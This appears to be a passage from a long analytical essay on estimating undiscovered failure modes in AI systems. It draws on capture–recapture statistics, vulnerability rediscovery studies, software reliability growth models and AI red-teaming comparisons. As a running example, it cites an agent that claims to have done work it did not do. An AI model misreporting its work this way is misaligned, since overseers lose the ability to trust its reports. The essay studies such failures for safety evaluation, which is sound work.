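Finders who think alike produce the first kind of error. Testers who took the same course, use the same tools or have read the same list of tricks tend to find the same modes, even if those modes are no easier for an outsider to find than any others. The extra overlap lowers the estimate. In the extreme case, two teams run an identical script and get identical results, and the formula gives an estimate of zero undiscovered modes.

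Software designers have had the same problem with design reviews, in which several engineers look for mistakes in the same design. Geer describes work on these reviews that Vander Wiel and Votta published in 1993. Bell Labs had been using a quota that required each reviewer to find between a fixed minimum and maximum number of faults per page. Vander Wiel and Votta wanted to estimate how many faults the reviewers had missed, using the overlap in what they found. They tested the idea on simulated reviews because nobody can control how hard real faults are to find, or repeat a real review enough times to get reliable statistics.

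They recommended grouping faults of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. In the example of 200 modes, the average counts give the correct totals, with 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50 for the easy group and 7.5 × 7.5 ÷ 0.375 = 150 for the hard group. But with an average overlap of only 0.375, the teams share no hard mode about two times in three. The original formula then gives no estimate for the hard group, and the corrected formula gives about 71. Vander Wiel and Votta warned that each group must be large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of its faults. The company would also have to identify the hard modes without using the teams' results.

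### What a third team adds

Geer suggests commissioning at least three independent penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, against the same target. Three teams give three pairs to compare. If the findings of teams A and B overlap heavily, but both overlap only slightly with team C's, then A and B probably search in similar ways.

Results from three teams can also show that some modes are easier to find than others. In the pool of 200, team A finds 49% of the modes that team B found, but 59% of the modes that both B and C found. If every mode were equally easy to find, the two figures would be the same. But the 59% is based on about 18 modes, so its error from chance alone is around 11 percentage points, and a single exercise would often not show the difference.

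Analysts can then fit a heterogeneity model, which allows modes to differ in difficulty and estimates how many are too hard to have been found. The estimate requires an assumption about the hardest modes. The table gives the average results for three teams searching three imaginary pools. In every pool, each team finds 37.5 modes on average.

| Pool | Found by one team | Found by two | Found by all three | Found by none |
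|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 modes, each with a chance of 0.49 | 29 | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 with a chance of 0.6, 150 with 0.05 | 35 | 23 | 11 | 132 |
| 50 with a chance of 0.6, 750 with 0.01 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 731 |

The company sees only the middle three columns, and any of those counts could easily be off by four or five. So it might barely have reason to suspect that the modes in the second pool aren't equally easy to find, but it couldn't distinguish 200 modes from 800. A version of Chao's formula for three searches, which gives only a minimum, puts the total for the second pool at about 86. That is better than 77, but the company still wouldn't know that more than half of the modes were missing.

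Software engineers have tried many such models. According to Geer, a 2004 review by Petersson and other researchers sorted them by whether some faults are harder to find than others and whether inspectors differ in skill, with a separate modelling approach for each of the four combinations. Geer adds that security is difficult on both counts, because vulnerabilities range from trivial to nearly impossible to find and the most skilled finders keep quiet about their work.

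### How often outsiders find a secret flaw

Security researchers have measured overlap because it affects whether a flaw should be kept secret. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret and exploit it, or tell the vendor so that the vendor can fix it. Secrecy is riskier if someone else is likely to find the same flaw.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

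*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), published the same year, reported a much higher rate. Of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in the bug records of four projects, 340 (12.7%) had been reported by two or more separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure was based on two cases out of 57. The first edition had rates for Chrome and Firefox about three points higher, partly because it counted cases in which Google's automatic testing tool had reported the same flaw twice, which are not independent rediscoveries.

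Some of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. RAND's collection was meant to resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated government, whereas Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to vendors, which are probably easier to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), support this explanation. Its customers received duplicates of 16.9% of the most severe flaws, against 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades. If finders also overlap least on the most severe AI failure modes, a single overlap estimate for all modes will be furthest off for the most severe ones.

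The studies also detected rediscovery in different ways. RAND could detect it only when a flaw in the private collection became public. If a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret, RAND would have missed the rediscovery. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could know the true rate without access to every flaw that every group had found. The 5.7% figure therefore looks more like a minimum.

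Herr and colleagues could count a rediscovery only if both reports reached the vendor before it released a fix, because after that people have little reason to report the flaw again. This makes their rediscovery rate too low, as does poor record-keeping. A Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so even this famous rediscovery is missing from the data.

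Other influences make the overlap too high. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how independent the finders were. When a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in one component, others look at that component too. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. That could be because finders were following the same leads, but it could also be because there was only a short time before each flaw was fixed.

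A capture–recapture estimate of the total number of flaws requires both a rediscovery rate and the number of flaws outsiders found. Under the usual assumptions, the share of one group's flaws that outsiders also find estimates the share of *all* flaws that outsiders have found, so the total is the number they found divided by that rate. At a rate of 5.7%, the total would be about 1,750 if outsiders found 100 flaws in a year and about 17,500 if they found 1,000. RAND could not know how many outsiders had found. A slide in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) accordingly offers two explanations for a low collision rate, that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are hard to find.

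### When several groups use language models

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor a set period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish the details. This practice assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research.

Some maintainers no longer believe that. In April 2026, Lang (2026) wrote to a public security mailing list, in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that even before the agreed publication date, his team at the software company Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups that used language models. He endorsed an earlier writer's advice to assume that any model will give similar results to anybody who asks a similar question. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language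 model as already public. Lbath and colleagues recount that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the planned disclosure. The Hacker News named the finders as Wiz, Calif and OpenAI.

Under the capture–recapture formula, a lot of duplicates would mean that the finders have nearly exhausted the pool. Duplicates could also mean that the finders are alike because they use the same few models, similar prompts and the same list of famous projects. Stopping the search makes sense under the first explanation but not the second.

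Some evidence suggests that models' work is correlated. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers had language models write three versions of the same program, so that the versions could cover for one another's mistakes. The gain in reliability was only 0.43 of what independent versions would have given. The experiment tested writing code, not finding flaws in it, but if several models make the same mistake, several may well overlook it too. The duplicates also arrived in a year when the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled. That is hard to reconcile with there being few left to find, though it isn't proof, since many more people were searching.

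A different kind of finder gives a better test. Suppose two groups using the same model each find 60 flaws in a program and share 45. The formula gives a total of 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80, and the groups have found 75 of them, so only five should be left. A third group then reads the code by hand and finds 30 flaws, of which six are among the 75. The three groups now have 99 different flaws, which disproves the estimate of 80. Treating the two model-using groups as a single finder gives 75 × 30 ÷ 6 = 375. That figure might be too high, because people and models may be good at finding different flaws, but the company would know that the first overlap mostly reflected how alike the two groups were.

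The Linux maintainers' rule makes sense under either explanation. If one group's model found a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too, however many other flaws the program has.

### Overlap between AI red teams

Published red-teaming results seldom come in a form that the formula can use. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) come close in one respect in *STAR*, which compares several efforts. They took about 3,800 to 4,000 dialogues from each of three red-teaming exercises (their own, one by the AI company Anthropic and one at the DEFCON hacking conference). They added about 3,200 real conversations in which a user had flagged something undesirable, then used an algorithm to sort everything into 20 clusters.

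Dialogues from Anthropic and from DEFCON both appear in all 20 clusters, but this overlap is not a basis for estimating how many failure modes remain undiscovered. The researchers fixed the number of clusters at 20 in advance, so the result 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20 does not mean that nothing is left to find. The clusters are topics, such as medical questions or celebrity information, so two teams can both ask about medicine and find entirely different failures. The clusters also include dialogues in which the attack failed.

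The distribution across topics is more informative. Two clusters, one for advice and recommendations and one for image analysis and software, contain 44% of the conversations that users flagged but only 0.9% of the red-teaming dialogues: 52 from the researchers' own exercise, 27 from DEFCON and 21 from Anthropic. Some of this gap is by design, because Weidinger and colleagues told their testers which rules to attack, and the exercises also tested different systems. Still, all three exercises, run by different organisers, largely missed the topics that users flagged most. When two red teams neglect the same area, their overlap elsewhere makes the search look more complete than it is.

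To produce usable overlap data, a laboratory would have to give at least two teams the same version of a system and leave it unrepaired until they had all finished. The teams should not see each other's notes, and each should log the tools, models and published tricks it used so that the laboratory can judge how alike the teams were. They should record every failure in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and analysts who don't know which team found which failure should do the matching. The teams should also log severity and hours spent, because the formula gives the same estimate whether a team took a week or a year to find 30 modes.

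The laboratory would also have to keep duplicate reports, which organisations often discard. Herr and colleagues found that many groups are unlikely to record an outsider's report of a flaw their own staff already knew about. A bounty programme that pays only the first person to report a failure discourages others from reporting it, so a laboratory that wants to measure the overlap may have to pay for the second report as well.

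## Models of discovery and repair over time

The company in the running example repaired nothing while it collected its 1,000 reports. Few real companies would do that, because customers would keep running into the unrepaired failures. Since the 1970s, software engineers have used reliability growth models to forecast how often a program will fail after more testing. These models assume that engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. They are also relevant to premise B, that discovery is slowing because fewer failure modes are left rather than because people are searching less.

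### Hours instead of weeks

Suppose the company's testers find ten new failure modes in one week and only five in a week three months later. If they worked 400 hours in the earlier week and 200 in the later one, they found one new mode every 40 hours both times. The weekly rate fell because they tested less, and nothing suggests that the pool of undiscovered modes shrank. A steady weekly rate can mislead in the opposite direction. If the testers find ten modes in both weeks but need 400 hours the first time and 800 the second, each discovery takes twice as much work in the later week, as it would if the pool were running out.

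Two weeks is too short to settle the question. A count of five discoveries has a typical random error of about two, so the later yield could easily be anywhere from one mode every 28 hours to one every 71 hours.

Researchers have met this problem with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, when the human driver takes over because the car has given a warning or seems to be driving unsafely. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) plotted disengagements against distance driven instead of calendar time because he found that early road testing was irregular and took up only a small part of each month. Accounting for distance also changes which company looks best. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed records in which Waymo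 had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's rate per mile was only a seventh of Zoox's.

Distance is still an incomplete measure of effort. Merkel notes that Waymo also tested its cars in simulation and on a private track, and was moving road tests to Arizona, which did not require companies to report disengagements. Engineers presumably used what they learned from this other testing to improve the cars in California, so the California miles understate the work behind each improvement. Hours are an incomplete measure of AI testing for similar reasons. An experienced attacker accomplishes more in an hour than a new recruit, and a team that starts using an automated attack tool does far more searching per hour.

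Discovery can also slow because people notice or report fewer failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that as a car's driving improves, the human driver is likely to trust it more, pay less attention and become worse at taking over. People who rarely see an AI agent make a mistake may likewise stop checking its work. Incentives can have a similar effect. Merkel warns that if regulators made a low disengagement rate a condition of approval, manufacturers might tell drivers not to take over in marginal situations. Similarly, a manager with a target for fewer new failure modes has a reason to classify an unusual report as a known failure mode.

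A company can check whether its reviewers are missing more failures over time by mixing a fixed set of known failures into their work every quarter and counting how many they catch. If the share falls, part of the slowdown in new discoveries comes from the reviewers.

### Three growth models

The Jelinski–Moranda model, from 1972, is the simplest. A program starts with *N* faults, and each of them causes failures at the same rate, φ. Engineers remove a fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After they have removed *i* faults:

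failure rate = φ × (*N* − *i*)

Every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and the rate reaches zero when engineers have removed all *N* faults.

The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, gives the expected number of failures by time *t*:

μ(*t*) = *a* × (1 − *e*^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the expected number of failures if testing continued forever, and *b* is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. The average curve has the same shape as in the Jelinski–Moranda model, with *a* in place of *N* and *b* in place of φ.

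The Musa–Okumoto model, from 1984, assumes that the failure rate falls by the same *proportion* with each failure found:

failure rate = λ₀ × *e*^(−θμ), which gives μ(*t*) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*)

The initial rate is λ₀, and θ sets how quickly it declines. Early repairs therefore reduce the rate much more than later ones, which is reasonable if the most common faults tend to appear first.

The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models imply a finite number of faults. The Musa–Okumoto model doesn't, because its expected number of failures grows logarithmically with time, ever more slowly but without limit.

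These formulas count failures, but with perfect repair each fault causes at most one. If each fault corresponds to one failure mode, the number of failures equals the number of distinct modes found, so μ(*t*) is a discovery curve. With λ₀ = 1 and θ = 1/14, the Musa–Okumoto formula is 14 × ln(1 + *n*/14), the logarithmic curve that fitted the invented record.

The choice of formula strongly affects forecasts. Suppose the company repairs each mode when its testers find it, and they find 48 modes in the first 500 hours and 12 in the next 500. Both formulas can match those two counts exactly.

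| Hours of testing | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 101 |

Under the Goel–Okumoto formula, the pool has 64 modes and the testers have four left to find. Under the Musa–Okumoto formula, they will find another 12 in the next thousand hours and about 41 in the next nine thousand. The Goel–Okumoto forecast is low because the formula treats all modes as equally easy to find. If that were true, testers who had found most of the common modes would also have found most of the rare ones.

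After the next thousand hours, the company could tell which forecast was closer, because four new modes and 12 are far enough apart. Growth models are better than a glance at the curve in this respect, because they make forecasts that can turn out wrong.

### What repair does to the counts

Turing's method and Chao's formula rely on repeat sightings. A singleton, a failure mode seen exactly once, is informative because it could have appeared again and didn't. If engineers repair a mode after its first appearance, its later sightings are what statisticians call censored, and the record no longer shows whether the mode was rare.

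Suppose the company had repaired each of its 60 modes as soon as it appeared. Its 200,000 sessions would then have produced 60 reports, all singletons, instead of 1,000. Turing's method would put the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at 60/60, or 100%. This is correct in a sense, because the company has repaired every other kind, but it doesn't help the company decide when to stop testing. Per session, the estimate would be 60/200,000, or 0.03%, more than three times the 0.009% from the unrepaired record. The 0.03% is the average rate of discovery since testing began, and the current rate is lower. Chao's formula would fail because it divides by the number of doubletons, which would be zero.

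Waiting for a second report before repairing each mode preserves the per-session estimate but distorts Chao's estimate of unseen modes. The 18 singletons would remain, so the per-session estimate would again be 0.009%. But the other 42 modes would all become doubletons, so Chao's formula would give 18² ÷ (2 × 42), or about four unseen modes, instead of 18.

In practice, engineers repair a dangerous failure within hours but may leave a garbled table for months. A mode that deletes customers' files might have caused hundreds of failures if left unrepaired, but it will appear in the log as a singleton, while harmless modes accumulate repeats.

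A company could keep its counts usable by preserving an unrepaired copy of the agent and running a sample of new sessions through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effects. The copy would supply the repeat sightings while the repaired agent serves customers. A cheaper option is to record the date of each repair and how many sessions came before it, then use a growth model, which needs only the times of the discoveries.

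### A worst-case bound

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a way to limit the failure rate of a repaired system without knowing how common each fault is. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, show that the expected failure rate after an amount of use *T* is at most:

*N* ÷ (*e* × *T*)

Here *N* is the number of faults at the start and *e* is about 2.718.

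Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it has caused none during *T* is *e*^(−λ*T*). If it has caused one, engineers have repaired it, and it no longer adds to the failure rate. On average, then, the fault adds λ*e*^(−λ*T*) to the remaining failure rate.

After *T* = 1,000 sessions, a fault that affects one session in 100 adds almost nothing to the expected remaining failure rate, because engineers will almost certainly have found it. A fault that affects one session in 100,000 has probably escaped, but it adds only about 0.001%. The worst fault affects about one session in *T*, here one in 1,000, because it is common enough to matter and rare enough to have a fair chance of escaping. It adds 1/(*eT*), or 0.037%, so *N* faults can add at most *N*/(*eT*).

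The company in the invented record repaired nothing, but the bound still applies because the modes that haven't appeared are the same ones that would remain in a repaired system. With Chao's estimated total of 78 modes and 1,000 reports, the bound is 78 ÷ (e × 1,000), or about 2.9%, compared with 1.8% from Turing's method.

Similar reasoning limits how many new modes to expect. If a mode has a chance *x* of staying hidden for 1,000 reports, its chance of staying hidden and then appearing in the next 1,000 is *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most a quarter. So 78 modes can produce at most 19.5 new discoveries on average in the next 1,000 reports. Good and Toulmin's formula forecast 12. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, extends the theory to the worst-case chance that a system will survive a further period of use without failing.

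The 2.9% bound isn't really a worst case, because it takes *N* from Chao's formula, which gives a minimum for the number of modes, and a worst-case bound needs a maximum. With 200 modes the bound would be 7.4%, and with 800 it would be 29%. A search by three teams could easily fail to distinguish a pool of 200 from one of 800. If the number of modes is unlimited, the worst-case formula gives no bound, even when the unseen modes together cause almost no failures.

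Growth models can't reliably estimate *N* either. Fitted to the same two figures, the Goel–Okumoto formula gives 64 and the Musa–Okumoto formula gives infinity. For conventional software, engineers can estimate *N* from the number of faults in similar programs of similar length. This method has no obvious equivalent for trained models, because nobody wrote their behaviour line by line.

The bound is useful to anyone who has a sound figure for *N*. It holds whatever the mixture of common and rare faults, and it gives a forecast on the day of release for any later date. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, violations of its assumptions make fairly little difference in the long run. The bound is pessimistic, though, because it assumes every fault has the worst possible failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*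 derives a lower figure by assuming that the logarithms of the faults' failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested. The bound is also a poor tool for showing that a failure is extremely rare, because halving it takes twice as much use.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Software engineers have compared growth models on many projects, and no single model has proved accurate on all of them. Merkel cites a 2012 comparison in which Ullah, Morisio and Vetro fitted a range of models to the defect histories of real projects. The Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz models fitted best. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped, rising slowly while testers learn, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. Zhao and colleagues report that choosing a model because its assumptions sound plausible has not worked well. They recommend fitting several models to the product in question and checking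 how accurate each one's earlier forecasts were.

Studies of security flaws disagree about whether discovery slows. Reports became rarer for OpenBSD but not for the web servers Apache and IIS. Even in OpenBSD, the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years, according to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos. Rescorla, who analysed the web servers, concluded that finding and fixing flaws may not make software much safer.

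Neither trend settles premise B, because the number of flaws found per year depends on both how many remain and how much people search for them. If more people examined the web servers each year, a constant yearly rate would mean that flaws were getting harder to find. If people lost interest in old OpenBSD code, reports would become rarer however many flaws remained.

Records of self-driving cars include the distance driven, so they allow a better test. Merkel used data from Waymo, which had driven more than 1.4 million miles in California, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. The Musa–Okumoto curve typically missed the cumulative count of disengagements by about 2.5 for both companies, and the Gompertz curve missed it by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. He then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the monthly figures and used them to forecast the rest. The Musa–Okumoto forecast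 was somewhat too low for Waymo and somewhat too high for Cruise, with wide margins of error. The fitting software produced no plausible Gompertz curve for either company.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on 51 months of Waymo's data, which included 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, they used every model to forecast the distance to the next. The forecasts differed, and most models consistently overestimated or underestimated the distance. The Goel–Okumoto model tended to overestimate it, as its assumption of a finite pool of failures would suggest, and the Musa–Okumoto model had the least bias. They then corrected each model's forecasts based on its earlier errors. After this correction, most models gave similar forecasts, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

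They still reject growth models as a basis for deciding that a car is safe. That decision depends on how the car will perform after its latest software change, but even a model that has forecast well for years only extrapolates a past trend. If the change made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

Later studies make the trend look less steady. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2021) fitted growth models that account for mileage to data from four manufacturers and found improvement for some. Pan and colleagues reanalysed those records, which cover December 2017 to November 2019. They found that disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, but stayed flat for Zoox. They could not distinguish Waymo's apparent decline of about 2%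 a month from no change after widening the margin of error, because its disengagements were more bunched than independent events would be.

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated disengagements of Waymo's cars in San Francisco by cause. Disengagements due to software discrepancies rose and then fell sharply after about six months, a pattern that a power law, the standard model they tried, fitted too poorly for forecasting. Disengagements due to perception, where the car's sensors failed to detect objects accurately, did not become rarer with time, and their rate per mile rose in cars that had driven more than about 18,000 miles. A single curve for all disengagements could have shown improvement even though perception failures were not becoming rarer.

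These studies test forecasts of failure events, which is not quite what premise B requires. A car can disengage a hundred times for the same reason. Disengagements may become rarer because engineers have dealt with a few common problems, and many kinds of failure could remain undiscovered. Disengagements are also an imperfect guide to danger because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they miss hazardous driving in which nobody takes over.

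### Repairing a trained model

The growth models treat repair as removing a fault completely and having no other effect, which is only roughly true even in conventional software. Merkel notes that fixes are often imperfect, and Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite evidence that repairs to security flaws sometimes introduce new ones.

A trained model may have no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose the company's agent sometimes sends customers' addresses to the wrong supplier. Engineers could require approval for its emails, which stops this failure whatever the model does but makes the agent less useful. They could add a filter that blocks messages containing an address, but it would miss an address written in an unusual form. Or they could retrain the model on examples of correct behaviour and hope that it generalises from them.

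*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which continued testing and repair are enough to defend against a fixed list of *N* possible attacks. It assumes that every unrepaired attack has at least a chance ε of discovery in each round of testing, that every discovered attack is effectively repaired before the next round, and that later updates never undo a repair. The chance that any attack remains after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. If ε is 1%, reaching 95% confidence that none remains takes about 740 rounds for 78 attacks and about 970 for 800.

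The number of attacks matters much less here than in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, because ε limits how hard an attack can be to find. If ε is 0.01% instead of 1%, the 740 rounds become about 74,000. A company cannot estimate ε from its record of failures, because ε depends on attacks that nobody has found.

Majumdar and Chavan also explain why the other two conditions are hard to meet. A defence that blocks one malicious prompt may let through a paraphrase of it, and further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Storing the old attack in a test database doesn't help unless somebody reruns the test after each update and acts on the result.

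A partly fixed failure mode can cause more failures than all the undiscovered modes combined. In the invented record, the most common mode, in which the agent claims to have done work it did not do, accounts for 300 of the 1,000 reports. If retraining prevents nine in ten of these failures, the same amount of use would still produce about 30 of them, compared with about 18 from all the undiscovered modes.

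The discovery curve is a poor record of partial repairs. If analysts file the cases that remain after a repair under the old label, the curve stays flat and the company may believe that it has fixed the problem. If they classify those cases as a new failure mode, the curve rises even though the agent is failing less than before.

A repair can also cause a different failure. After a user obtains instructions for poisoning a neighbour's dog, engineers might add a filter for questions about poison, and the chatbot then refuses to help somebody kill garden weeds. If engineers introduced this new mode after 150,000 of the company's 200,000 sessions, it has had only 50,000 sessions in which to appear, and the most it can add to the failure rate is four times the maximum for a mode present from the start. Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, with a *T* of 200,000, would therefore understate the risk.

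Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and tighter controls as repairs, but they want developers to treat the system as a new version after each one, test it again and compare its failures before and after the change. For agents, they suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or in tool calls, which are the requests an agent sends to other programs.

Nobody appears to have fitted a growth model to the failures of a language model, although research on the reliability of language models has grown since 2025. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the older statistics of software testing, but it assesses reliability for a given pattern of use and does not follow a model through repairs. The nearest case that Pan and colleagues describe is an image classifier, a much simpler kind of trained model. Faddi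 and colleagues attacked it with deliberately distorted pictures, retrained it and fitted growth models to the number of mistakes. Adding details such as the strength of the attack to the growth models improved the fit. The classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover during retraining, which a model of steady improvement would not predict.

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to missing data. Public collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how much use the system had, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A developer has the missing figures in its own logs. For each failure, it would need the number of sessions or tool calls before it, the system version, the date and type of any repair, and the result of rerunning the original failure and several paraphrases after each later update. The developer could then fit both formulas to the first two-thirds of its record,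 as Merkel did, and see which, if either, predicts the rest.

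## Failure modes the search cannot reach

A growth model's forecasts can closely match the last third of a record even if the search can't find some failure modes, because the same kind of search produced the whole record and those modes are missing throughout. Testing premise C, that the search can reach the modes that matter, requires evidence from outside the record.

Suppose a mode causes a share *p* of customers' failures and a share *q* of testers' failures. The chance that testers miss it in *n* reports is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so on average it adds *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ to the chance that a customer's next failure is of a kind the testers haven't seen. Turing's method, applied to the testers' reports, gives *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ instead. The two figures are equal when *q* = *p*. The table compares them when *q* differs from *p*, for a mode that causes 1% of customers' failures, after 1,000 test reports.

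| Share of testers' failures | Added to customers' true chance of a new kind | Added to the estimate from test reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004% | 0.00004% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0% | 1% | 0% |

After a million reports, the testers would almost certainly have found a mode with a 0.01% share of their reports. A mode with a share of zero could still cause 1% of customers' failures, and the testers' record would contain no sign of it. Li and colleagues' correction for testers who favour some tasks doesn't help here, because it multiplies a count by a known ratio and the count is zero.

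The other estimates have the same limit. If the company's two red teams send only short messages in English, their findings will overlap more and more as they find most of the failure modes that such messages can reveal. The capture–recapture total, Chao's estimate and the ceiling of a Goel–Okumoto curve will all settle near the number of modes the teams have found, which will be about right for short English messages but will leave out modes that only other inputs reveal.

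### Five million runs of one line

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz such software. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, found the flaw without human help.

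FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". Real video has only a few slices per frame, but a file can have 65,536 of them, and one is then numbered 65,535. The decoder mistakes an empty position next to a block in that slice for part of the slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the bug.

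If those runs used independent random files, testers could be 95% confident that the chance of the next random file triggering the flaw is below about one in 1.7 million. That estimate could be accurate, but an attacker doesn't choose files at random and can deliberately build one with 65,536 slices. A code coverage curve would also have misled the testers, because it would have counted the line as covered after the first run.

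Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program. The flaw is therefore better evidence about what a search can reach than about how dangerous flaws can be.

### OpenBSD before and after 2026

In a 2006 paper, Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, were declining. This is some of the best evidence that a pool of flaws can run low.

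Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data reliably. When packets go missing, the receiving machine reports which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. An attacker could send a single report that closed the only gap and opened a new one. OpenBSD would then try to attach the new gap to the list entry it had just deleted, and crash.

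An input could satisfy the condition, even though the range in the report had to start both before the gap and after the last confirmed data. The positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around, and OpenBSD did not check where the range started, so a start about two billion positions away passed both comparisons. A reviewer could easily have read the code and concluded that no input would satisfy the condition.

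OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, so the flaw was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The decline they measured was real, and people probably reported fewer flaws because fewer remained of the kind they knew how to find. But the decline was weaker evidence that OpenBSD had few flaws of any kind. Carlini and colleagues say that a thousand runs of their search, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced several dozen further findings in OpenBSD. They do not say how many of those findings humans have confirmed.

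### Claimed and confirmed flaws

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large software firms access to Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the May counts for those projects.

| Flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model reported, all severities | 23,019 |
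| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Reviewers confirmed nine in ten of the candidates they checked as real, and about six in ten as serious. Anthropic extrapolates from these rates to nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as checked ones. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to the 90-day disclosure period, patches it had missed, and overloaded maintainers.

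Later counts give critics more evidence. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings by then but had published entries for only 7,349. It had marked about 1,650 as duplicates, withdrawn 419 and listed 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

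Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity. Six in 25 is far below the May figure of nine in ten, but the samples differ. The May figure covers candidates that the model rated as serious and that reviewers checked before sending them on. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders judge its figures, and denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities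 than other models.

The argument about reach doesn't depend on the large totals. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times the number Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Using public records rather than Anthropic's ledger, Lbath and colleagues found that severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code were reported several times more often in 2026 than before. Earlier searches had missed those flaws for at least a decade, regardless of how capable Mythos is.

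### More effort or more reach

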